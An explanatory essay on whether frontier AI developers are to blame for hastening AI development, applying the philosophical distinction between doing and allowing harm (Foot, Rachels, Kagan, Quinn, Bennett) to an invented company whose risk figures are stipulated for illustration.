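# Whether hastening AI development is culpable: doing harm, allowing harm and the responsibility of developers

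## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. "Capability" means what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Some people who run or work for these companies say that AI may cause a catastrophe, in the worst case the death of everyone, and that their own work brings it closer. Whether they are to blame for hastening it is mainly a question of moral philosophy, though law and psychology help answer it. The question draws on an older dispute about whether harming people is harder to justify than allowing them to be harmed.

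Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has stated most of the puzzle itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls the company's decision to build AI anyway a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalled the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and granted that being ahead speeds up the field. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reported that a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said the builders earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work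 on keeping AI systems to the aims people intend, reportedly agreed and put his own estimate above 10 percent within ten years. That report is second-hand and comes from a hostile commentator. Amodei thinks that careful builders can make the risk very small, and that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

So a developer believes that its product may kill very many people, speeds its arrival, and adds that others would build it anyway. The last two points are in tension, because the developer has hastened the product only if no rival would have built it just as soon. Some critics also reject the idea that the technology is coming regardless. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to an earlier essay by Amodei that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. He also observed that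 the company asking for a slower race was winning it.

### Four questions that share a word

People who argue about whether hastening AI development is culpable tend to say that a developer is or is not "responsible". The word covers at least four questions: whether the developer contributed causally to a harm, whether it did the harm or merely allowed it, whether it acted wrongly, and whether anyone is to blame. An answer to one seldom settles another, but in public debate people often argue as if it did.

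Causal contribution is the easiest of these terms to satisfy. Someone who goes on holiday without watering the houseplants contributes to their death, and most current theories of causation agree, according to the encyclopedia entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. On the counterfactual theory, very roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and the plants would have lived had he watered them. In this wide sense, a person contributes to a drowning by pushing the swimmer under or by declining to throw a rope. Showing that an AI company contributed to a disaster therefore leaves most of the moral questions open, including whether it did the harm or only allowed it.

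The counterfactual difference an agent makes is the gap between what happened and what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. A shop assistant who refuses to sell cigarettes makes little difference if the shop next door sells them. Developers claim replaceability when they say that others would build much the same systems if they held back. Even if they are right, it does not follow that they caused nothing. If Anna takes the last slice of cake while Ben is reaching for it, she empties the plate, even though Ben would have emptied it had she not. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause brings about an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

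Hastening an event means making it happen earlier than it otherwise would have. A gardener who grows tomatoes under glass, for example, may eat them in June instead of July. When the thing hastened is a dangerous technology, the whole dispute may depend on how much the difference in timing matters.

### Doing, allowing, and moving one's limbs

To do harm is to be its author, as when someone pushes a boulder down a hill onto a walker. To allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm one could have prevented, without being its author, as when a bystander sees the boulder coming and does not shout. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the author, and their definitions sort some cases differently. A useful starting point is *Killing and Letting Die*, in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot called a person "the agent" of a harm if that person started or sustained the sequence of events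 that led to it. Someone who sends poisoned food to starving people starts a fatal sequence. Someone who keeps back a donation to buy a winter coat lets a sequence that began elsewhere continue. In both cases people die who would have lived had that person acted differently, but hardly anyone thinks the two have done the same thing.

The difference between doing and allowing harm often lines up with the difference between acting and failing to act, but some cases seem to be exceptions. Foot (1967) mentions one in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than allowing it to be spoiled, so he does harm by staying at home. The opposite case is a donor who telephones her bank to cancel a direct debit to a charity. She acts, yet Fiona Woollard, a philosopher who has published on the distinction,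 told Richard Marshall in an interview that such a donor merely allows harm, because she only stops her own money from helping. Not everyone accepts these classifications, but they at least make it unsafe to infer that a company has done harm because it acted, or that it has merely allowed harm because it failed to do something.

Foot also showed how little the movement matters by comparing a hospital respirator that runs until somebody switches it off with one that somebody has to switch on every morning. Ending treatment requires an act with the first and an omission with the second, but she thought the moral problem was the same.

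Enabling harm falls between pushing the boulder and failing to shout. It means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm already under way. Foot's examples are pulling out a plug so that water flows and opening a door so that an animal gets out. She treated this as a kind of allowing, and later writers have disagreed with her. The category matters for AI because much of what people fear from its early arrival is the loss of barriers, namely safeguards that there would otherwise have been time to build.

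Three other matters easily pass for the distinction between doing and allowing, and *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates them from it. Intention is one. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed her, while a man who lets a child drown for the inheritance intends the death and merely allows it. Foot described a real case in which merchants sold, as cooking oil, oil that they knew to be poisonous. They wanted sales, and nobody's death was part of the plan, but she had no hesitation in counting them as murderers. An AI company that wants only revenue, or only cures, has not thereby shown that it would merely allow a catastrophe. (The merchants knew that the oil was poisonous, which is more than any AI developer claims to know.)

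Whether someone does harm or merely allows it does not depend on how probable the harm is. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals may kill him even though he had a 20 percent chance of surviving, while the only person who could water a plant merely allows it to die by doing nothing, even though its death is then certain. The difficulty of avoiding the harm does not settle the question either. Someone who doesn't throw a life preserver to a drowning person allows harm, even though throwing it is easy. Someone whose light vehicle rolls into a pedestrian after its brakes fail does harm, even though she may have to cling to a tree to prevent it. Companies in a commercial race find it hard to hold back, which may affect how much we can ask of them, but that difficulty does not mean they merely allow harm.

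### Wrongness and blame

Most people accept, at least in practice, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm. This principle is called the constraint against doing harm. It means that you may decline to rescue a stranger if you would die in the attempt, but you may not kill a stranger to save your own life. Doing harm can still be acceptable, as in killing in self-defence, and allowing harm can still be inexcusable, as when parents let their children starve.

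The argument that AI will bring great benefits is a proposed justification for hastening its development. Foot's standard for justification was strict. She held that we could not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes in manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning were a side effect. A developer that accepts some danger in the hope of curing diseases looks uncomfortably like that manufacturer. But the danger from AI is a chance of death spread over everybody, including the people who hope for the cures, whereas the fumes kill one person for the sake of others. A person's ex ante risk is her chance of being harmed, judged before the outcome is known. A drunk driver raises a pedestrian's ex ante risk even if she gets home unhurt. Foot's example leaves open whether imposing such a risk falls under the same constraint as poisoning someone.

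An act is wrong if it should not be done. The agent is culpable if he or she deserves blame for it, which also depends on knowledge, control and excuses. Suppose a cook serves nuts to an allergic guest because the manufacturer mislabelled the packet. The cook did harm and, given the facts, should not have served the dish, but it would be unreasonable to blame her. A person can also be culpable without causing harm, like a drunk driver who happens to hit no one. A frontier developer that publishes warnings about its own technology may deserve credit for candour, but it can't plead ignorance as the cook can.

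One kind of act can be easier to justify than another and yet deserve more blame when it is unjustified. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Your right to keep the police out of your home gives way more easily than your right to keep out ordinary citizens, since the police can have a good reason to enter, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, doing harm might need a much stronger justification than allowing it, even if unjustifiably allowing harm is just as bad as unjustifiably doing it. A person can also have a moral reason to do something without being open to blame for not doing it. Woollard pointed out that she has an obvious moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody is entitled to blame her for staying at home.

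Complicity is responsibility for a wrong through contributing to, or taking part in, what others do. It is often the basis for blame when many people contribute to one outcome. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, shares responsibility for the burglary without stealing anything. If criminals or careless rivals cause the catastrophe, complicity may be the charge that best fits the developer. It may also fit individual employees better than any claim that they themselves did harm.

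### Why a few months could matter

Whether hastening AI development is culpable matters only if it makes a difference when a dangerous capability arrives. Early arrival may be harmful because it leaves people less time to prepare. In that time, researchers learn how to make the systems safe, legislatures write rules, and everyone else adapts, for instance by repairing software that the new systems could break into. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on safety. This was his judgement, and he gave no measurement to support it. He also thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is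 right, a month gained at one stage may be worth far more than a month gained at another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slow pace of lawmaking to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He contrasted this with AI models, which went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

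Hastening AI also brings its benefits sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and anyone who expects AI to speed up medicine must expect some people to die because of delay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed biology, neuroscience and economic development among the fields where he hopes for enormous advances. Greater wealth a few years sooner would matter most to people who are poor now. He also worries that authoritarian states would use a pause to develop powerful AI first, which would make the outcome worse as well as later. Hastening is thus not harmful by definition, and anyone who calls it culpable has to claim either that the preparation lost was worth more than the benefits gained or that the benefits could not justify the risk.

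### An invented company

One invented case helps keep the questions separate. A company, Delta, has 4,000 staff. Because of Delta, a dangerous capability arrives two months sooner than Delta's rivals would have reached it. Each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. (A rise from 5 percent to 6 percent is one percentage point.) All these numbers are made up for the example and are not estimates of the size, speed or danger of any real company.

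The stipulations establish that Delta made a counterfactual difference and how much time it amounted to. They also partly support the defence from replaceability, since rivals would have built the capability later anyway. They do not settle whether Delta would be doing harm. The system that finally kills people might belong to a rival or be in the hands of a criminal unknown to Delta, and Delta took away two months in which somebody might have found a safeguard. Taking away that time resembles pulling out a plug, but Delta also built the capability and brought it into the world, which looks much more like pushing a boulder.

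The figure of 0.1 counts only lost preparation. It leaves out cures, safety methods that Delta might publish for others to copy, and any good example it might set for the industry. Amodei believes that a careful company at the front can, by such means, make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. If that were true of Delta, it might add less risk overall than the lost months do alone, or even reduce the risk. Whether it is true of any real developer is a hard factual question. But we can take the risk added by a lost month as fixed and ask what would follow for Delta if nothing offset it.

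The example also includes the 4,000 staff because a verdict on the company does not apply equally to each of them. They include engineers who removed the last technical obstacle and people who run the payroll. Some know about the danger and could slow the work, while others could resign without delaying it.

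## What pairs of cases show about killing and letting die

Philosophers who ask whether doing harm is worse than allowing it often begin with killing and letting die, because the harm is equally grave in both. Real examples make poor evidence because they differ in other ways too. A murderer and someone who gives nothing to famine relief also differ in what they want, what they know and how much they would have to sacrifice to behave better. So philosophers invent two cases that differ only in that one agent kills and the other lets someone die, and then ask whether one behaved worse. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls this the contrast strategy. The reasoning is like that of a gardener who fertilises one of two rows of beans with the same soil and sun. If that row grows taller, the fertiliser probably explains it.

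### The jeep and the bathtub

In the first of Foot's two stories, some people are hurrying in a jeep to rescue five others from the incoming tide. They hear of one person in danger from some other disaster, but they have no time to save him and leave him to die. In the second story, one person who is otherwise safe is stuck on a narrow road, and the jeep would have to run over him to reach the five. In both stories, going on means that one person dies and five live, yet most of us feel that the rescuers may go on in the first and must stop in the second. Foot concluded that we may sometimes let a fatal sequence run its course for a gain that would not justify starting one.

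She also used a pair of cases about doctors. If one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, the doctors may refuse it to the one in order to save the five. But they may not cut up one patient to provide organs for five. The jeep case is a cleaner comparison because doctors who take organs need the patient's body, so a critic could say that the wrong lies in using him. The rescuers in the jeep don't need the man on the road and would prefer that he weren't there.

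*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels 1975) describes a pair of cases that seems to show that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push the child's head back under, but the child drowns without Jones doing anything.

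Rachels thought it no defence for Jones to say that he only stood there, and few readers will want to defend him that way. Since the two men differed only in that one killed and the other let die, Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He was arguing against an American Medical Association policy that condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop treatment in some cases. He thought people believe killing is worse because the killings they hear about are mostly terrible murders, while cases of letting die mostly involve humane doctors, so they attribute to the killing a wrongness that comes from the motive.

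### Adding and multiplying

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argues that there is a gap between Rachels's bathtub cases and a general conclusion about killing and letting die. As *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports his argument, Rachels needs both the verdict on Smith and Jones and the premise that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Without that premise, a factor could make no difference in the bathtub cases and still matter in others.

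According to Kagan, this premise depends on the assumption that each moral factor counts for or against an act by a fixed amount, whatever other factors are present, and that the act's moral status is the sum of these amounts. On that assumption, if the fact that Smith kills adds nothing to the case against his act, killing adds nothing to the case against any other act.

Kagan asked why the factors should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way. Price and quantity multiply, for instance, so doubling the price of coffee matters to most customers but makes no difference to someone who buys none.

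A made-up rule shows how this could work for killing. Each death counts 10 points against an act, and each life saved counts 10 points in its favor. Someone who lets a person die gets full credit for the lives saved, but someone who kills gets only a tenth of that credit. The act is wrong if the points against it exceed the credit received.

| Case | Points against | Credit for lives saved | Share the agent may claim | Balance against the act |
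|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith drowns the child | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Jones lets the child drown | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The jeep runs over one to save five | 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| The jeep leaves one to save five | 10 | 50 | 1 | −40 |

Suppose a reason counts only a tenth as much toward justifying a killing as toward justifying letting someone die. Smith and Jones then act equally badly, because an inheritance justifies neither act to any degree. In the jeep case, the same rule makes killing wrong and letting die permissible. If morality worked like this, Rachels would be right about Smith and Jones but wrong that killing is in general no worse than letting die. The example does not show that morality does work this way, but it shows that his general conclusion does not follow from his verdict on the two men.

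The gap is just as much a problem for people who think that killing is worse. If they infer from the jeep example that killing is worse than letting die in every setting, they make the same mistake in reverse, because the rule in the table gives Smith and Jones the same score. Kagan pointed out that if such inferences were sound, one good pair on each side would prove a contradiction. Rachels claimed that the difference never matters in itself. Foot has less to prove, because she claimed only that it sometimes does, and one well-matched pair is enough to show that.

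Foot's answer to Rachels fits the table quite well. A child in a bath has a claim on the adult beside him to be left alone and also a claim to be pulled out. The second claim rests on charity and on the special care we owe to children. Foot saw no reason to think that violating one claim is less bad than violating the other. In the road case, the need of the five overrides the single man's claim to help, but it does not override his claim not to be run over.

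Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defended addition against part of this criticism. On one view inspired by Kant, it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy. Happiness then makes one situation better and the other worse, which looks impossible if it always adds the same amount of value. Brown replied that this refutes only a naive kind of addition, which counts overlapping parts twice and is absurd anyway, because it makes any fact joined to itself worth twice as much as it is. That is possible only if everything is worth nothing. A more careful definition is compatible with the view about happiness, but it does not support Rachels's inference, because on that definition the difference in value between one pair of cases no longer determines the difference between another pair.

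### Are Smith and Jones really equal?

Other critics deny that Smith and Jones acted equally badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mention Trammell's worry that both men's malice is so overwhelming that we might miss a further difference between killing and letting die.

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Frances Kamm tried to get around this by asking what losses we could impose on each man. Suppose the child would come back to life if we killed the man who had been in the bathroom with him. Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones.

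Rodgers (2019), in *The Equivalence Thesis and the (In)Significance of Violating Negative Rights*, found a similar difference where much less was at stake. Andrews hides a colleague's signed form behind a cabinet, and the colleague loses $200. Brown plans to do the same, but a gust of wind blows the form behind the cabinet first, and she leaves it there. Rodgers thinks that Andrews owes her colleague the money, while Brown does not obviously owe anything. But he adds that Rachels's side could accept this by saying that Andrews's debt arises from what she did without making it any worse than what Brown did.

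That reply seems to weaken Kamm's test too. Someone who breaks a neighbour's vase by accident should probably pay for it, though nobody would call her wicked. Kamm may therefore have found a difference in what the two men owe afterwards rather than in how badly they behaved. Likewise, an AI developer might owe a great deal to the victims of a disaster without being much to blame for it.

In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill returned to a case he published in 2018. He objected that Smith and Jones have different options. Jones can kill the child or let him die, but Smith cannot merely let his cousin die, because nothing else threatens the boy. Hill therefore added a third case, in which Jones finds the child already drowning and insists on killing him anyway. Hill judges this worse than what either man does in the original pair, and thinks the best explanation is that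 killing is worse than letting die.

Kopeikin, a critic of Hill's, suspected that the extra violence misleads us, or that we are judging Jones's character instead of his act. He proposed a pair of cases in which a man finds his cousin unconscious in the water and doesn't care whether the child dies by his hand. He flips a coin, then gently holds the child down if it lands heads and watches if it lands tails. Killing and letting die do seem equal here. Hill shares this impression but distrusts it, because drawing attention to luck tends to make different acts seem alike. For example, if two drunk drivers mount the same kerb and one of them kills a family, what they did also begins to look the same once we dwell on the fact that only luck separates them.

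Hill replaced the bath case with one involving gas to remove the violence. Jones notices a gas leak that will kill the child, patches it, and then releases a gentle gas of his own. Hill still finds this worse than letting the leak kill the child. He also asks why preferring to kill would reflect worse on Jones's character if killing is no worse than letting die. The preference would then be like a murderer's insistence on a green T-shirt instead of a red one, which nobody would hold against him.

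This is ingenious, but it leaves another explanation open. A man who insists on killing a child who is about to die anyway may be crueller than one who waits. If so, the two men have different motives, and the stories were meant to keep motive the same.

Another of Hill's pairs avoids the difficulty and is closer to commercial life. In the first case, you spend $3,400 over four years on things like video games, fancy beer, dental work and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the second, you get the same things in exchange for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks the first is permissible and the second is not. You press buttons and have the same ordinary wants in both cases, so neither whether you move nor what you want can explain the difference.

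### Justifying an act and blaming the agent

On Warren Quinn's view, as *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains it, the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because doing harm needs the stronger justification. His example of the police break-in showed that a right can give way easily and still be serious to violate. In the bathtub cases, Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so each may be as bad as the other. *Fifty years of killing and letting die* makes a related objection to Rachels's medical conclusion, which is that he took a reaction to a case in which letting die is impermissible and applied it to cases in which it is permissible.

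The rule in the table gives the results Quinn's view requires. Letting one person die is permissible when it saves at least one other, while killing one person is permissible only when it saves at least ten. If the agent saves nobody, killing and letting die are equally wrong. If the agent saves five, only killing is wrong. If the agent saves twenty, neither is wrong.

Quinn held that blame for violating a right depends much more on the agent's motive and the expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. Rescuers who ran over the man on the road would act wrongly, but their aim would be to save five people, and it would be harsh to judge them as we judge Smith.

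If a developer's conduct counts as doing harm, the developer needs stronger reasons to justify it. Cures and economic growth that would justify failing to prevent a risk might not justify creating it. But whether the developer did harm or allowed it does not determine how much blame it deserves if its reasons fall short. A company that merely allowed a catastrophe, without a good reason, could be in much the same position as Jones. A company that hastened a dangerous system because it sincerely and reasonably believed this would save lives might have acted wrongly, yet deserve much less blame than one that took the same risk for money.

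### A matched pair for AI

The invented company Delta brings a dangerous capability forward by two months, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. In a 
second case, other companies are about to reach the same capability on the same date, and a licensing office could delay them all by two months simply by ordering one more round of tests. The office knows everything Delta knows, but does nothing. In both cases, the capability arrives on the same day and would have arrived two months later if the agent had acted differently. The added danger and the benefits of having the technology sooner are also the same. We also assume, for the sake of argument, that hastening is a way of doing harm.

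Even so, much of the rest refuses to stay fixed. Delta wants revenue, or cures, or to be first, while the officials may only want a quiet afternoon. Delta profits from the two months and the office does not. We could give the officials shares in AI companies, but then they would be corrupt, which is a new wrong that Delta does not share. Nor is Delta's profit like Smith's. Smith gains from the death itself, as did the gravediggers in Foot's discussion of the poisoned oil, who passed it on in order to create orders for graves. Delta gains from speed and would lose everything in a catastrophe, so on this point it is closer to the merchants who sold the oil for cooking. (Foot counted the gravediggers and the merchants alike as murderers, so the difference may not help Delta much.)

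Delta would lose sales and perhaps its place in the market if it held back, whereas the office needs only to issue an order. The office also has a duty to protect the public, much as an adult has a duty to a child in the bath, and it is not obvious that a company has the same duty.

The cases also differ in the number of agents. Delta can hold back by changing its own conduct, but the office has to interfere with several companies, each of which has decided for itself to build the system.

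Making Delta the agent in both stories fixes some of this. In one, Delta uses a new training method and reaches the capability two months early. In the other, a rival discovers the method, and Delta doesn't enforce a patent that would let it stop the rival for two months. If Delta earns as much from royalties as it would have from using the method, and holding back would cost it the same in both stories, then motive, profit and cost are about equal. But no rewriting can remove the rival. A child can slip in the bath without anyone causing it, whereas an AI system arrives only if somebody builds it, so allowing it to arrive early means allowing somebody else to build it early. If Delta seems worse when it uses the method itself, we can't tell from this pair whether that is because it did harm instead of allowing it, or because the rival takes some of the blame in the other story.

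Comparing the two cases can still show whether a critic is consistent. Someone who condemns Delta solely because two months of preparation were lost has the same reason to condemn the office. If she condemns only Delta, she must have another reason, and she should say what it is.

Some of the mismatches are useful too, because we know which case they make look worse. Behaving better would have cost the office little and Delta a lot. That difference by itself makes the office look worse, so anyone who still thinks Delta is worse cannot be reacting to the cost. Profit makes Delta look worse, so a harsher verdict on Delta might only reflect dislike of people who make money from danger.

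Because the benefits are equal in both cases, we can also ask Quinn's question directly. Would having cures two months sooner justify the office in doing nothing, and would it justify Delta in pressing ahead? If the answers differ, the distinction between doing and allowing harm may matter in the way Quinn claimed, although the presence of rival companies might also explain the difference. But all this assumes that Delta does harm by hastening development. Our judgments about the pair can't establish that, because it depends on what makes someone the author of a harm.

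## Attempts to define the difference between doing and allowing harm

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of doing harm, as opposed to allowing it, and critics have found awkward cases for all of them. We can apply the definitions to two versions of the Delta catastrophe. In the first, the runaway, Delta loses control of its own system, which kills people. In the second, the copy, a rival uses a method that Delta published to build a similar system, which kills people. In both versions, researchers were a month away from finishing a safeguard that would have prevented the deaths, so everybody would have lived if the capability had arrived two months later.

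### Foot's sequences

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Foot's account distinguishes four relations an agent can have to a harmful sequence of events. An agent does harm by initiating the sequence or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent merely allows harm by enabling the sequence or by failing to take a step that would have halted it, which Foot calls forbearing to prevent.

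The definition works well for a pair of cases in Woollard's survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, that closely resemble Foot's two jeep stories. A mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital. In the first case, she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she drives on, she forbears to prevent his death. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get through only by pushing it towards the trapped man. If she does, she initiates the sequence that kills him.

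Quinn objected that people can allow harm when no harmful sequence is under way. In his example, a helpful man usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death, but it seems odd to say the neighbour was already in danger when he left. Woollard replied that the sequence must be suitably independent of the agent, but the order of events doesn't matter. If a rescuer passes a trapped man hours before a boulder starts to roll towards him, she still merely allows him to die. Suitable independence can't mean causal independence, because then the harm would have happened whatever she did, and it would be odd to say she had done or allowed it. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, had already called Foot's account promising but incomplete, because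 it doesn't explain what makes something part of a sequence.

Foot could probably accommodate hastening, though it isn't one of her four relations. Suppose a boulder is rolling slowly towards a path and will arrive after the walkers there have gone. Someone shoves it, and it crushes them. He has plainly killed them, even though the boulder was coming anyway. Foot said that a person who sustains a sequence initiates a new stage of it, and that seems just as true of a person who speeds one up. So in the runaway, Delta does harm, even though AI was coming regardless.

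In the copy case, the rival starts the fatal system. Delta's early success left people without a safeguard, but the safeguard did not yet exist, so Delta didn't strictly remove it. Enabling is still the closest of the four relations, which would mean that Delta merely allowed the harm. A critic could reply that the fatal sequence began when Delta published the method, and the four definitions don't specify where a sequence begins.

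### Quinn's most direct contribution

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticised Foot's account and relied on the difference between action and inaction instead. On his view, an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if her most direct contribution is an inaction. When several facts about what someone did help to explain a death, one is less direct than another if it explains the death only by explaining the other. The mountain rescuer's driving helps to explain why the trapped man died, but only because it explains why she didn't free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore her failure to free him, so she allows his death.

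Quinn thought that you can do harm through the action of an object as well as through your own. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you notice someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you choose not to because you want to reach the people in the water. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the track although you do nothing, because the train acts on your behalf by taking you where you want to go. In his view, if you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if another passenger had stopped it, you would merely let the person die.

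This is an odd result, since you sit still in both cases and the train runs over the same person. In an earlier version of *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected to a different account on the grounds that we should be able to tell doing from allowing without looking into the agent's mind. Her objection seems to apply to the train case as well.

A more basic difficulty is that Quinn never explained what an action is. Jonathan Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, pointed out that someone who pushes a vehicle off a cliff also fails to leave it alone. If leaving it alone is an action, the vehicle falls because of an inaction. Quinn would have denied that leaving it alone is an action, but he gave no reason. Even when someone clearly acts, Quinn's account can give the wrong answer. A donor who telephones her bank to cancel a payment to charity acts, so she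 would count as doing harm. Quinn suggested that such cases might need special amendments, but according to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* he never said what they were.

On Quinn's account, Delta does harm in both versions. It released the system in the runaway and published the method in the copy, and these actions help explain the deaths in some way other than by explaining why Delta failed to do something. A company would instead allow harm if its engineers could have built the safeguard but were busy with a harmless product, because their work on the product would explain the deaths only by explaining why they didn't build the safeguard.

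Quinn's train case also closely resembles a version of the runaway case. Suppose Delta notices that it is losing control of its system while there is still time to shut it down, but leaves it running because customers are paying for it. Delta wants the system to keep running, so Quinn could say that Delta kills people even though its staff do nothing.

### Bennett's proportion of movements

Bennett tried to define the difference without using the word "action". He considered all the ways the agent could have moved at the time, including staying still. She did the harm if most of them would have avoided it, and allowed it if most would have led to it. Suppose a vehicle is standing on a slope above a cliff. Only a few specific movements, such as a hard shove, will send it over, so if she pushes it over, she does the harm. If the vehicle is already rolling and she could stop it by putting a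 rock in its path, only a few specific movements will save it, so if she lets it fall, she allows the harm.

Bennett could not simply count the ways of moving on each side, since there are infinitely many of both, so he compared how specific they were. Each movement that would send the rock into the vehicle's path, such as a kick, can be paired with an "echo", a movement just like it except that it misses the rock. With one echo for each successful movement, the two groups take up equal parts of the space of possible movements. But each successful movement has many possible echoes, and countless other movements don't look like an attempt at all. The movements that leave the vehicle to fall therefore take up far more of the space.

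Quinn's best-known objection to Bennett's definition uses two cases. In the dust case, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit if Henry stays completely still, and the resulting explosion will kill Bill. Any movement will prevent this, so most of the ways Henry could behave would save Bill, and on Bennett's definition Henry does harm by staying still. In the detector case, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. Most of the ways he could behave would kill Bill, so on Bennett's definition he merely allows the death if he waves an arm. Nearly everyone would say instead that Henry allows harm in the dust case and does harm in the detector case. Quinn added that Henry may stay still in the dust case if he has to in order to save five others, but may not move in the detector case to save five.

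Bennett defended his account. He suspected that we assume staying still is always one of many ways to let something happen because it usually is. But if a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves, he seems to kill her by keeping still. This example shows that a person can do harm without moving, but not that Henry does so in the dust case. It also gives us no reason to accept that someone who sets off a bomb by waving has only allowed it to explode.

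Bennett's definition is about how people move their bodies, so applying it to a company means looking at what its staff could have done. Very few of the ways in which Delta's 4,000 staff could spend a year would produce a dangerous capability two months early, so on this definition Delta does harm in both the runaway and the copy. (Bennett himself worried that his definition measures arm swings and foot shoves when morality is about things like sharing and betraying.) But once the system is running, only a few precise steps will shut it down. If Delta then leaves it running, even for the revenue, it merely allows what follows on Bennett's definition, whereas Quinn would say that it kills.

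Neither answer accounts for Delta having launched the system. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a relevant case from the philosopher Hanna. A woman has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, although we should normally save five people rather than one. But Hanna also thinks the woman may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. On this view, failing to warn him would be worse than ordinary allowing, but not as bad as a new act of poisoning. If Hanna is right, Delta has a stronger duty to recall its own system than a bystander has to stop it.

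Bennett did not think that his distinction mattered in itself. If someone's movement kills, it is hard to see why it should matter how many of the other movements they could have made would also have killed. He suggested that we think killing is worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid, since most other things we could do would not kill. Delta is an exception because nearly anything else its staff might do would avoid the harm, but at a high cost to the company. If Bennett is right, that Delta does harm rather than allows it adds nothing to the case against it.

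### Kagan's attack

Kagan objected to the distinction between doing and allowing harm itself in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). His *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991) described the book as an attack on two common beliefs: that there are limits to the sacrifices we must make for others, and that some acts are forbidden even when they would do the most good overall. Both beliefs depend heavily on that distinction. Woollard pointed out that if there is no moral difference between killing and letting die, then either we may kill to protect our personal projects or we must constantly make sacrifices to save strangers.

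The simplest test Kagan considered is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This test correctly distinguishes holding a swimmer under water from failing to rescue one, because the first swimmer would have lived without the agent and the second would have drowned anyway.

Kagan then imagined a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and his brother starves. If the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. By this test the king killed his brother, although he clearly only let him die. The test can also go wrong in the other direction. In another of Kagan's cases, a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off because he exists, but he has still harmed her. Woollard thinks we can handle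 the wife's case by asking whether this particular harm, the wound, would have occurred without the king. That doesn't help with the brother's case, because his starvation would not have occurred without the king either.

One repair is to imagine the agent absent instead of never born. If the king had been away, his brother would still have starved, so the test correctly counts the king as merely allowing the harm. But an agent's absence can also change too much. In Bennett's example, a fool sets a vehicle rolling towards a cliff only because he sees the agent standing there. If she had been absent, the vehicle would have stayed where it was, so by this test she destroyed it merely by failing to stop it. The test also wrongly counts a torturer as merely allowing harm if a colleague would have taken his place.

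The philosopher Alan Donagan asked what would have happened if the agent had been present but unable to act, as if asleep or in a trance. Howard-Snyder replied with a story about a man asleep on a hillside. He wakes to see a rock rolling towards him and realises that if he steps aside, it will pick up speed and kill some children below. He stays where he is, and the rock hits him and stops. Surely he stopped it, but it would also have hit him and stopped if he had stayed asleep, so by Donagan's test he merely allowed it to stop.

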